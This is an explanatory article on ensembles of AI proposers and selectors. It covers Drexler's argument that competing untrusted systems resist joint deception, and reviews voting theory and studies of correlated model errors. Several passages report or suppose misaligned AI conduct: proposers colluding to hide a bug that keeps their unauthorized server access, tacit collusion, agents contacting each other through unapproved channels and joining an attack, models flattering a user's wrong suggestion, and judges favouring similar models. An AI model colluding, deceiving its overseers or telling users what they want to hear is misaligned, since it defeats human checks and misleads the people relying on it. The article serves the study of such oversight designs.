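# Ensembles of competing AI proposers: answer quality and the risk of collusion

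## What are proposer ensembles, and what are they meant to achieve?

A proposer ensemble is a group of AI systems that all receive the same question, plus a method for producing a single answer from their responses. The systems are usually language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can use that ability to answer questions, write code or draft plans. People build these ensembles mainly to get better answers. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that they can also be used to get honest answers from AI systems that nobody has reason to trust.

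Suppose an engineer has a web server that runs out of memory every few hours. She sends the logs to five language models, each from a different developer, and asks for the cause and a fix. Three models identify the cause as a cache that never empties, one as database connections that stay open, and one as a bug in a software library. These five models are the proposers. The selector is whatever turns their proposals into one answer, and the choice of selector can change the result. A vote would pick the cache. A sixth model acting as judge might pick the best-written explanation. An automatic check that applies each fix to a copy of the server and tracks its memory for a day might show that the library proposal was right, even though only one model made it. The engineer could also read all five proposals and decide for herself, perhaps after asking other models, called critics, to look for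 faults in each one.

Her ensemble is mixed because its proposers run on different models. If she had asked one model the question five times, she would have had a same-model ensemble. The five answers could still differ, since a language model normally picks its words with some randomness, but they would all share any gaps the model's training left.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a small working example called LLM Council. By his description, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council*, it sends a query to several models, has them review and rank one another's work, and leaves the final response to a "Chairman" model. Each model is thus a proposer first and then a critic. The reviewers do not learn which model wrote which answer, according to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy*. The chairman is only loosely a selector, since it writes a new answer from the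 material and need not adopt any proposal whole. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells subscribers a similar feature that merges several models' answers and marks where they disagree, as AiNews reported in *Perplexity launches Model Council*.

### Drexler's proposal

Drexler's version of the idea is much older than these products, and he had far more capable systems in mind. It dates from conversations about AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and the chairman of Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write it up, but Drexler (2018) said in the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* that he did so only after "decades of procrastination."

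The written argument appeared as section 20 of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report describes advanced AI as a collection of services that perform limited tasks, rather than a single agent with its own goals. Section 20 addresses an objection to relying on AI systems for answers to hard questions, including questions about AI safety. Systems that could answer better than any person would be very useful, but they might lie. According to the objection, they would lie together if they were used to check each other.

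Drexler replies that joint deception is fragile and that designers can avoid the conditions it depends on. They have ordinary reasons to do so anyway, because anyone who wants good answers will ask several diverse systems, which then compete "implicitly", and will add diverse critics, any one of which could expose a false answer. He concludes that adding more untrustworthy components can make the whole system safer if they are arranged correctly.

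The argument assumes that designers can control what information reaches each system, which was more plausible in 2019 than it is now. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes incidents from 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, made contact through channels nobody had approved. In one, OpenAI agents met in a shared cache of software packages, and most of those active there joined in an attack. The evaluators had deliberately relaxed some safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use. But it shows that designers may be wrong about which systems can communicate.

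In 2022 Drexler republished the section as a forum post, with small changes. In 2019 he had written that the potential for collusion falls as the number of systems rises, but in the post he wrote only that larger numbers can make collusion harder. He also added an afterword on the logic of his case. He takes his opponents to claim that superintelligent systems would collude under every arrangement. One arrangement under which they would not collude is enough to refute that claim, so describing a different arrangement that fails does not answer him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, replied that systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate regardless. Drexler's logic works against the claim he describes, but showing that a safe combination exists does not tell someone with five particular models whether those five will collude.

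Drexler calls the wider design an "open agency", with "agency" in the sense of an organisation. Drexler contrasts it with the usual picture of dangerous AI, in which one opaque system holds a goal, forms a plan and acts on it, and people may learn of the plan only from the action. An open agency breaks up that sequence. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which Drexler published in January 2025 in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, divides the work into proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing. In the engineer's case:

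- Proposing: the five models compete to suggest fixes, and most of what they write goes unused.
- Choosing: the engineer decides, with critics to point out problems and lay out the options.
- Executing: a separate agent applies the chosen fix in steps, within a set budget and schedule.
- Overseeing: other systems monitor the result and report to her, and she revises the plan if memory use climbs again.

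A proposer ensemble covers the first two of these tasks. The separation also lets critics and people read the plan before anyone acts. Drexler cares less about whether people can follow the process that produced a proposal, as long as they can understand the proposal itself.

The four tasks in Drexler's model are roles, and he says that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them. The same model may therefore serve as both proposer and critic. In the discussion under his 2022 post, Drexler granted that, for some purposes, several copies of one model have to count as a single source of information. Splitting up the roles does not by itself supply the diversity that his argument needs.

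Drexler's most recent restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (covered in Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?*, January 2026), is more confident than his first statement of the idea. He argues that practical designs routinely give AI systems opposing roles, and that trust comes from the structure of the whole system, without any guarantee about its parts. His arguments rest on incentives and on analogy with human institutions. None of these texts reports an experiment on whether AI systems collude.

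### Two claims

The proposal combines the claim that several diverse proposers give better answers than one with the claim that proposers competing for selection cannot keep up a coordinated deception. Either claim could be true without the other.

To answer well, an ensemble needs a right answer among its proposals and a selector that picks it. The chance that at least one proposal is right is called the ensemble's coverage. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) measured coverage and selection separately for seven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on 555 multiple-choice questions. The best single model got 95.3% right. A simple vote among all seven got 88.6%, presumably because the weaker models often outvoted the stronger ones. A perfect selector, which would pick a right answer whenever any model gave one, would have scored 99.8%. That figure somewhat overstates the models'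 ability, because each question had four options, and seven models guessing blindly and independently would include the right one about 87% of the time. The best selector that Nee and colleagues built, a vote weighted by each model's record on other questions, got 96.2%, less than one point above the best single model.

Adding proposals can make answers worse. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) gave one model 200 research questions, first alone and then with answers from three other models to draw on. The model got 46.5% right alone, 41.5% with three weaker proposers, and 62.0% with three stronger ones from Google, xAI and Anthropic. A single answer from the stronger group raised its score to 55.3%, so more than half of the gain came from the quality of the proposers rather than their number.

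The claim about honesty concerns deception rather than mistakes. A model makes mistakes whether or not anyone can check its answers, but a deceptive model might answer truthfully every question the engineer can verify and lie on the one she cannot. She would then learn very little from its good record.

Drexler's remedy is to make the lie unlikely to succeed. Suppose the library bug gives AI systems unauthorized access to the server, and keeping that access would serve the goals of all five proposers. A false diagnosis from one of them works only if the selector picks it over four other proposals and no critic faults it. If one proposer reports the bug, the engineer can test that report and expose the deception. So all five have to take part, and each has to be confident enough that the others will. The proposers compete because only some proposals get selected, not because anyone told them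 to beat their rivals. A defector, meaning a proposer that breaks the arrangement by answering truthfully, may therefore gain by doing so.

This reasoning assumes that the models behave as though selection mattered to them. It also assumes that the selector can recognize a true answer among the proposals, and both claims depend on this. In Nee and colleagues' test, voting missed right answers among honest mistakes. It would do no better with one truthful proposal among four coordinated lies, and would probably do worse, since liars can shape their story to suit the selector.

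### Four ways to agree on a falsehood

If all five models wrongly identify the cache as the cause of the problem, the engineer cannot tell from their agreement why they gave the same wrong answer. Drexler's argument about rivalry addresses only one of the possible causes, collusion.

The models may have made a shared error, meaning the same mistake without any coordination. All five might have learned from one popular but outdated page about that server software. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of five fraud detectors that run on a single base model. When fraudsters find a phrasing that the model misreads, all five detectors let the fraud through. Selectors can share errors too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' writing in many languages. In 8.9% of comparisons, five judges unanimously reached a verdict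 that human annotators rejected. Over half of those cases were mild, in that the judges preferred one text and the annotators saw a tie.

The models may instead have copied one another. If they discuss the problem before answering, one confident message about the cache can persuade the other four. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from shared error as a second cause of what it calls false consensus, because here the discussion creates the agreement, and each model that changes its answer adds to the pressure on the rest. The resulting consensus can look firm even if no model was very confident in the claim at first. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) finds such failures among medical systems that discuss a case together.

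A third possibility is that the models have similar bad aims and act on them separately. For example, the engineer might mention that she suspects the cache, and each model might independently tell her what she seems to want to hear. Nee and colleagues found that when a user suggested a wrong option to a model that had just answered correctly, the seven models they tested gave up the right answer in 3.9% to 62.2% of cases. It is debatable whether a trained habit of agreeing counts as an aim. Either way, the models in an ensemble would have no arrangement with each other that a defector could break.

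The remaining case is collusion, in which the systems coordinate on outputs that serve their own ends and defeat the purpose of having them compete. For example, all five might blame the cache to keep the access that the library bug gives them, each relying on the others to do the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation defines collusion more broadly, as any cooperation between AI systems that people do not want. In an Anthropic study summarised in *Guardrails Between Agents*, AI agents that set prices colluded. The same study found that agents built on one model tend to make the same choices, so a single poor decision recurs across many of them. Someone who only counts identical outputs could easily confuse this repetition with collusion.

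The engineer can narrow down the possible explanations by changing the set-up. If she keeps the models apart until each has answered, they can't copy each other. If she leaves her own suspicion out of the question, they can't agree with it to please her. If she adds a proposer with quite different training, it may not share the others' error, although that depends on how much differently built models differ in practice. Collusion is the hardest to rule out because it may survive all three changes. It can be tacit, meaning the systems collude without communicating, leaving no messages for her to intercept.

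## How much can several proposers gain over one, in theory?

Suppose the engineer's five models are honest and any wrong answers are mistakes. The number of mistakes the ensemble removes depends mostly on whether the models go wrong on the same questions. The simplest theory assumes that their errors are unrelated.

### Voting when errors are independent

The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem in 1785. In it, an odd number of voters decide a yes-or-no question by majority, such as whether the cache is causing the crashes. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others.

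With three proposers, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are right, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) because any of the three can be the one that errs. At p = 0.8, these probabilities are 51.2% and 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The same calculation gives 94.2% for five proposers and 96.7% for seven.

The figure keeps rising because, when each proposer is right more than half the time, two extra voters correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one. They can change the result only if the sides were one vote apart and both newcomers back the side that was behind. Going from three proposers to five at 80% accuracy, the newcomers correct the answer on 6.1% of questions and make it wrong on 1.5%, a net gain of 4.6 points. With enough voters, the majority is almost certain to be right.

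By the same argument, voting lowers accuracy when each proposer is right less than 50% of the time. If each proposer is right 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a vote among three is right 35.2% of the time and a vote among five 31.7%, and adding more voters moves accuracy towards zero.

The 50% line applies only to questions with two possible answers. A server can crash for many reasons, so models that misdiagnose a crash may each give a different wrong answer, and voting is less accurate when they agree on the same one. If five models are each right 40% of the time and no two ever make the same mistake, two right votes are enough to win. The most popular answer is then right about 71% of the time, with ties broken at random.

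These averages also don't show how reliable a particular vote is. On a yes-or-no question where both answers were equally likely beforehand, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies this formula to panels of AI systems. For five proposers at 80%, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time and a four-to-one majority 98.5%. A three-to-two majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one model alone, and such splits occur on about a quarter of questions.

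### Coverage

A majority vote discards right answers that only a minority of proposers give. If errors are independent, all n proposers are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so coverage, the probability that at least one is right, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the five proposers at 80%, coverage is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, compared with 94.2% for the vote. The 5.8-point gap comes from questions that only one or two proposers answer correctly. A perfect selector would recover all of it, but real selectors fall short.

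Adding a weak proposer can make a vote less accurate, but it never lowers coverage. If five independent models are each right 40% of the time, at least one of them is right 92% of the time. High coverage is meaningless on a yes-or-no question, because proposing both "yes" and "no" always includes the right answer, but it helps a lot on an open question like the engineer's if she can test each fix.

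### When proposers share a mistake

Independence is a demanding assumption. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that it requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of all the votes. But real jurors hear the same evidence, and if it misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others. Likewise, the engineer's five models all read the same logs. If the logs leave out the faulty library, adding more models will not help much, even if developers built them very differently.

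A small example shows how shared errors limit the gain from voting. Suppose that in 15% of cases something misleads all five proposers into the same wrong answer, and that in the other 85% they err independently. For each to remain 80% accurate overall, it must be right in 0.80/0.85, or 94.1%, of those other cases. A vote among the five is then right in 99.8% of those cases, and in 0.85 × 99.8%, or about 84.8%, of all cases. Three proposers would have reached 84.2%, and no number of them can exceed 85%.

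Five proposers gained 14 points over one when their errors were independent. Here they gain less than 5 points, and a better selector can add almost nothing, because coverage also stops at 85%. In the misled cases, no proposer gives the right answer.

Unanimity also adds little reliability in this example. Five models in full agreement are wrong 19% of the time, which is hardly better than one model alone. Split votes are right 99% of the time because the shared mistake never produces a split. The example is artificial, but Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, describe a related effect in a more realistic model of committees that approve or reject proposals. If the members' judgements are more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a warning sign.

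In their model, each member's judgement of a case has a component that all members share and a component of its own. Adding members averages out the individual components but leaves the shared one untouched. If ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the common component, a majority vote with unlimited members still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal curve. At 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, this leaves an error rate of 11.7%, compared with 20% for one member. With most of the correlations that Li and Hai measured between open-weight language models from different families, between 21% and 90% of a single model's error would remain. A group of 80% proposers could then reach somewhere between 82% and 96%, which is too wide a range to be much use without measurements of the particular models.

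### The effective number of proposers

Some questions have a numerical answer, such as how many hours the server will run before it fails. A natural selector for these is the average of the estimates. Suppose each of n estimates is right on average, its error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two estimates have correlation r.

The variance of the sum is then made up of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of proposers:

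m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Five proposers are worth about 2.8 independent ones if r is 0.2, and 1.7 if r is 0.5. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand proposers are worth slightly less than two independent ones. The formula assumes that the estimates have no common bias. If all five models overestimate by three hours, their average is also three hours too high.

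*Odds Law* (2026) derives the same formula for votes from how tightly the share of right votes clusters around its average, but the formula is only a rough guide for votes. In the example with the 15% shared mistake, the correlation between two proposers' errors is 0.71, so five proposers have an effective number of 1.3. A different ensemble can have the same accuracy and correlation but behave quite differently. In one such ensemble, 26% of questions are tricky, each proposer independently gets 24% of those right, and every proposer gets all the other questions right.

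| Five proposers, each 80% accurate overall | Correlation of errors | Majority of five | Coverage of five | Majority of unlimited proposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 94.2% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Same wrong answer on 15% of questions | 0.71 | 84.8% | 85.0% | 85% |
| Tricky questions, with independent errors on each | 0.71 | 76.2% | 93.2% | 74% |

On tricky questions, a vote does worse than a single proposer, but a good selector could gain a lot. *Odds Law* shows that, for proposers drawn from one population, a very large vote is right on exactly those questions where each proposer is more likely right than wrong. The correlation between pairs of proposers does not determine how many such questions there are. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an extreme case in which a bare majority of the voters, chosen at random each time, is right on every question. The vote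 is then always right, even though each voter in a group of five would be only 60% accurate.

### Disagreement and squared error

For any set of estimates, biased or not, the squared error of their average equals the average of their individual squared errors minus their disagreement. Disagreement here means the estimates' average squared distance from their own average.

Suppose the server will fail after 10 hours, and the five models estimate 6, 9, 11, 12 and 17. Their average is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 1, 1, 4 and 49, which average 14.2. The squared distances from 11 are 25, 4, 0, 1 and 36, which average 13.2. Subtracting 13.2 from 14.2 gives 1, the squared error of the group average. The relation holds in general because each model's error is the sum of two differences, the model's estimate minus the group average and the group average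 minus the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged across the models, the cross terms cancel because differences from an average sum to zero.

Since disagreement is never negative, the squared error of the averaged estimate can't exceed the average squared error of its members, though it can exceed that of the best member. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the averaged estimate better. If the last model had estimated 27 hours instead of 17, disagreement would have risen from 13.2 to 53.2, but the average individual error would have risen further, to 62.2, and the squared error of the group would have risen from 1 to 9. A proposer that differs from the others helps only if it adds at least as much to disagreement as it does to the average individual error.

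### Searching for a solution

Designing a fix is more like searching a large space of possible designs than answering a yes-or-no question. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated such a search. They arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a simple algorithm with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the solutions that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to an improvement. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, so the group got stuck only at a solution that none of its members could improve.

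Hong and Page compared the ten solvers that scored highest alone with ten picked at random. With step lengths of up to 12, the best solvers averaged 92.6 as a group and the random ones 94.5. The best solvers tended to use the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. But the random group had only a small disadvantage in individual ability to overcome, since in one typical run the best single solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3.

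They also proved that, for some group sizes, a random group from a big enough pool of solvers beats an equally large group of the pool's top performers. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that none always finds the best solution, that every other solution can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver has the best average score. A large random group will include every type of solver, so it never gets stuck short of the best solution. The group of top performers does get stuck, because the pool contains enough copies of the single best solver to fill the whole group, and they all get stuck in the same places.

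The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), criticized nearly every part of this. Her counterexample to the theorem as stated relies on a solver moving to an equally good solution without improving anything. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but she considered the result trivial because a group assumed to always succeed will beat a solver assumed to sometimes fail. She illustrated the proof with six types of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce all six types. Ten thousand throws will produce more than fifty copies of the best type, so the "best fifty" are identical, unlike the best candidates in any pool an employer hires from.

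The clones are less absurd when the solvers are AI systems. Choosing between fifty runs of the best model and a mixture of models is close to the choice in the theorem, although a language model's answers vary from run to run, so its copies need not all get stuck in the same place. The charge of triviality still holds. The theorem assumes that the solvers can jointly reach the best solution from any starting point, which is what one would want to find out about five actual models. It also assumes that every solver can tell which of two solutions is better, which amounts to assuming a perfect selector.

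The conclusion can change when the assumptions do. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) derives an "ability trumps diversity" theorem from modified assumptions. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found that the simulation is similarly sensitive. They first replicated the original result, with the random group winning on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes. On such landscapes, a solver that does well on one has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers were merely lucky. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother by giving neighbouring solutions similar values, success began to carry over from one landscape to another. Beyond a certain smoothness, the group of top performers won by a small margin. The random group came out ahead again when solvers were allowed a wider range of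 step lengths.

One of Thompson's objections was that the random group won because it was random, since groups with the maximum diversity by Hong and Page's measure did worse than a typical random group. Grim and colleagues answered this by measuring diversity as the number of different step lengths among a group's members. Groups built to maximise that number beat the random ones, which suggests that the range of available methods matters more than chance.

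Geller and Misiurewicz's *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023) uses a simpler model without clones. It represents a problem by the skills that could help with it, so a problem is hard when few skills would help. In one example, there are 20 skills and two teams of two. In the more able team, both members have the same two skills, each of which works half the time when it is relevant. In the diverse team, the members have four different skills between them, each of which works 40% of the time when it is relevant. When only one of the 20 skills can help, the diverse team succeeds 8% of the time and the more able team 7.5%. When any skill can help, the more able team succeeds 94% of the time and the diverse team 87%. Diversity mattered more on the hard problems in this example, but Geller and Misiurewicz do not claim this as a general rule.

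In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on this literature to argue that scientific breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of AI systems rather than from one superintelligent system. They write that Hong and Page proved that diverse groups "can be expected to outperform expert groups" on sufficiently difficult problems. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, and Singer himself co-wrote the 2019 paper that warned against reading the result so broadly. Language models that do well on one set of programming problems usually do well on similar ones, which suggests that their success comes more from transferable ability than from luck.

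Other parts of their case do not depend on the theorem. They cite research on stomach ulcers, where an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause and most researchers came to blame excess acid. A few dissenters continued to support the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right but would have been discarded by a majority vote. They also argue that a group can assign some members to be careful and others to be bold, a combination that is hard for one system to achieve. Both arguments favour keeping unusual proposals available until someone can test them. But proposers have to see one another's work to improve on it, as the solvers in Hong and Page's model do, and they may then also copy one another's mistakes.

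Singer and Garzino Demo think one model playing several roles is not diverse enough, because all the roles share the gaps in its training. They think instructions to adopt different perspectives and random variation between runs help somewhat, but that the deepest differences come from training data and architecture. They expect systems that differ in those ways to make errors that are "far less likely to be correlated", but they offer no measurements to support this.

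## How often do differently built models make the same mistake?

Researchers can test whether differently built models make different errors if they have enough models and enough questions. Software engineers asked the same thing about human programmers in the 1980s, and their answer largely holds for AI systems today.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss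 the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But some inputs made eight programs fail at once, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone still make mistakes on the same parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

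Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, or about 700 and 40 failures per million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed fewer than two times per million. Critics blamed the students' working methods for the programs' tendency to fail together, but a NASA-led group that included one of those critics later found the same tendency in another set of programs. Some programs failed together even though their faults seemed unrelated, because the same inputs exposed faults in different parts of the code.

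In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages and got 48 programs that passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points lie nearly in a line.

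Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. About 32% of the possible trios still failed, each on 416 inputs on average and none on more than 419. These counts are so similar that nearly all of the remaining failures probably came from one fault shared by at least two programs in each failing trio.

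*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the theoretical gain from voting is achieved in practice. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems. Single programs had an average reliability of 88%, and a vote among five raised it to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

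The choice of models mattered much more. Votes among five programs from the least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept 69% of the possible gain. Even so, no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 98% alone. The most reliable pair reached 97%.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had taken the same shortcut, although they failed in 16 different patterns. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the task depended on the grid's layout.

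### Models that choose the same wrong answer

A wrong answer wins a vote only if enough proposers give it. Multiple-choice tests can measure how often models make the same mistake, because two models that are both wrong may have picked different options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models in this way. On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, the data covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time there, compared with 13% for random choice.

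Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers. Test writers pick wrong options that will tempt people, so two models with nothing in common might still choose the same one. Such agreement makes a vote among models less reliable to the same degree, whatever causes it.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement on wrong answers, holding the others fixed:

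| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, accuracy matters far more than who made the models in explaining how often they make the same mistake. These features leave much of the variation unexplained, and some pairs' agreement is hard to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

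The same study simulated a job market in which each employer picks a language model at random and interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. Some of those applicants were probably weak candidates whom any good screener would reject, so the gap overstates how often the models make the same mistake.

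Shared errors also mislead a selector. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for grading the others. Such a judge marks correct any wrong answer that matches its own, and marks right answers wrong on any question it misses. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on the other 20%, and if they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions, the weaker model's score rises from 60% to 72%. In the real data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

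*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias when judges graded written answers directly. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had done better, with 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

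Their measure of resemblance corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply by being right. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

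Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. This supports Kim and colleagues' result, although both studies draw on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so they are not fully independent. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. Their weaker models often made simple mistakes that the strongest avoided, such as writing programs too slow for large inputs. The trend may depend on the task, and on whether shared mistakes are measured by identical wrong answers or by failures on the same test.

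### Law questions and rough estimates

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may overstate the agreement somewhat, because if the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

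A vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, which beat 11 of them and was about ten points above their average of 74.6%. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together, but the vote scored lower than Gemini partly because the many weaker models could outvote it.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but guessing inflates this coverage figure more than it did in Nee and colleagues' test. Fifteen models choosing at random among four options would reach 98.7%, so the figure is almost useless for estimating how much a better selector could recover.

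Numerical estimates avoid that problem because there is no short list of options to guess from. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 fairly small models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59. By the formula for the effective number of proposers, 30 proposers with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty runs of a single model, whose errors correlated at 0.91, are equivalent to 1.10.

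All 15 models tended to guess too high for quantities below about two million and too low for larger ones. This tendency explained only a small part of their shared error. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, different models' average errors on each question still had correlations between 0.60 and 0.69. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams, but the mixture was not reliably better than the best of those teams.

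None of these models did any extended reasoning before answering, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. Errors in the strongest systems of late 2026 could be correlated quite differently. The study is better evidence that shared errors can outweigh the benefit of using more models than it is of how large the effect would be in the engineer's five models.

### Why models share mistakes

Models might share mistakes because they learned from the same text, some learned from other models' outputs, their developers use similar methods, or some questions mislead almost anyone.

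Misleading questions clearly contribute to shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students had taken similar courses but worked independently, and their programs still failed on the same inputs. Of the ten questions the models most often got wrong in the Colombian test, two depended on a document missing from the prompt, one depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A more varied set of models would not fix any of these problems.

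A faulty answer key can make models look more alike than they are, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in the key for 5.5% of their questions, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Bad keys might matter more for very accurate models, which have few real errors left. This could partly explain why similarity rises with accuracy, but Goel and colleagues did not find that harder questions explained the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on them.

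Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found evidence that something about the particular pair of models matters too. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to compare how the models write. A compressor saves space by exploiting repetition, so two texts with similar sequences take up less space together than apart. If C is compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

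(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y))/(the larger of C(x) and C(y)).

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.6. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters in each answer and measured the distance again, to remove the part of the distance that came only from the length of the texts and the characters in them.

They compared this distance with how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Their baseline accounted for how likely the other 36 models were to choose each wrong answer, so a mistake common to all the models would not count as a special similarity between two of them. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, with a modest correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The correlation was negative on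 all ten benchmarks, but it shrank to −0.13 and −0.11 with two better measures of meaning.

Tieman and Markou call what they measure the diversity of the "generative process", but compression cannot show why two models write alike. They might do so because they were trained on the same text, because one learned from the other, or because their developers trained them in similar ways. The result shows that misleading questions are not the whole explanation, but it does not distinguish among these other causes.

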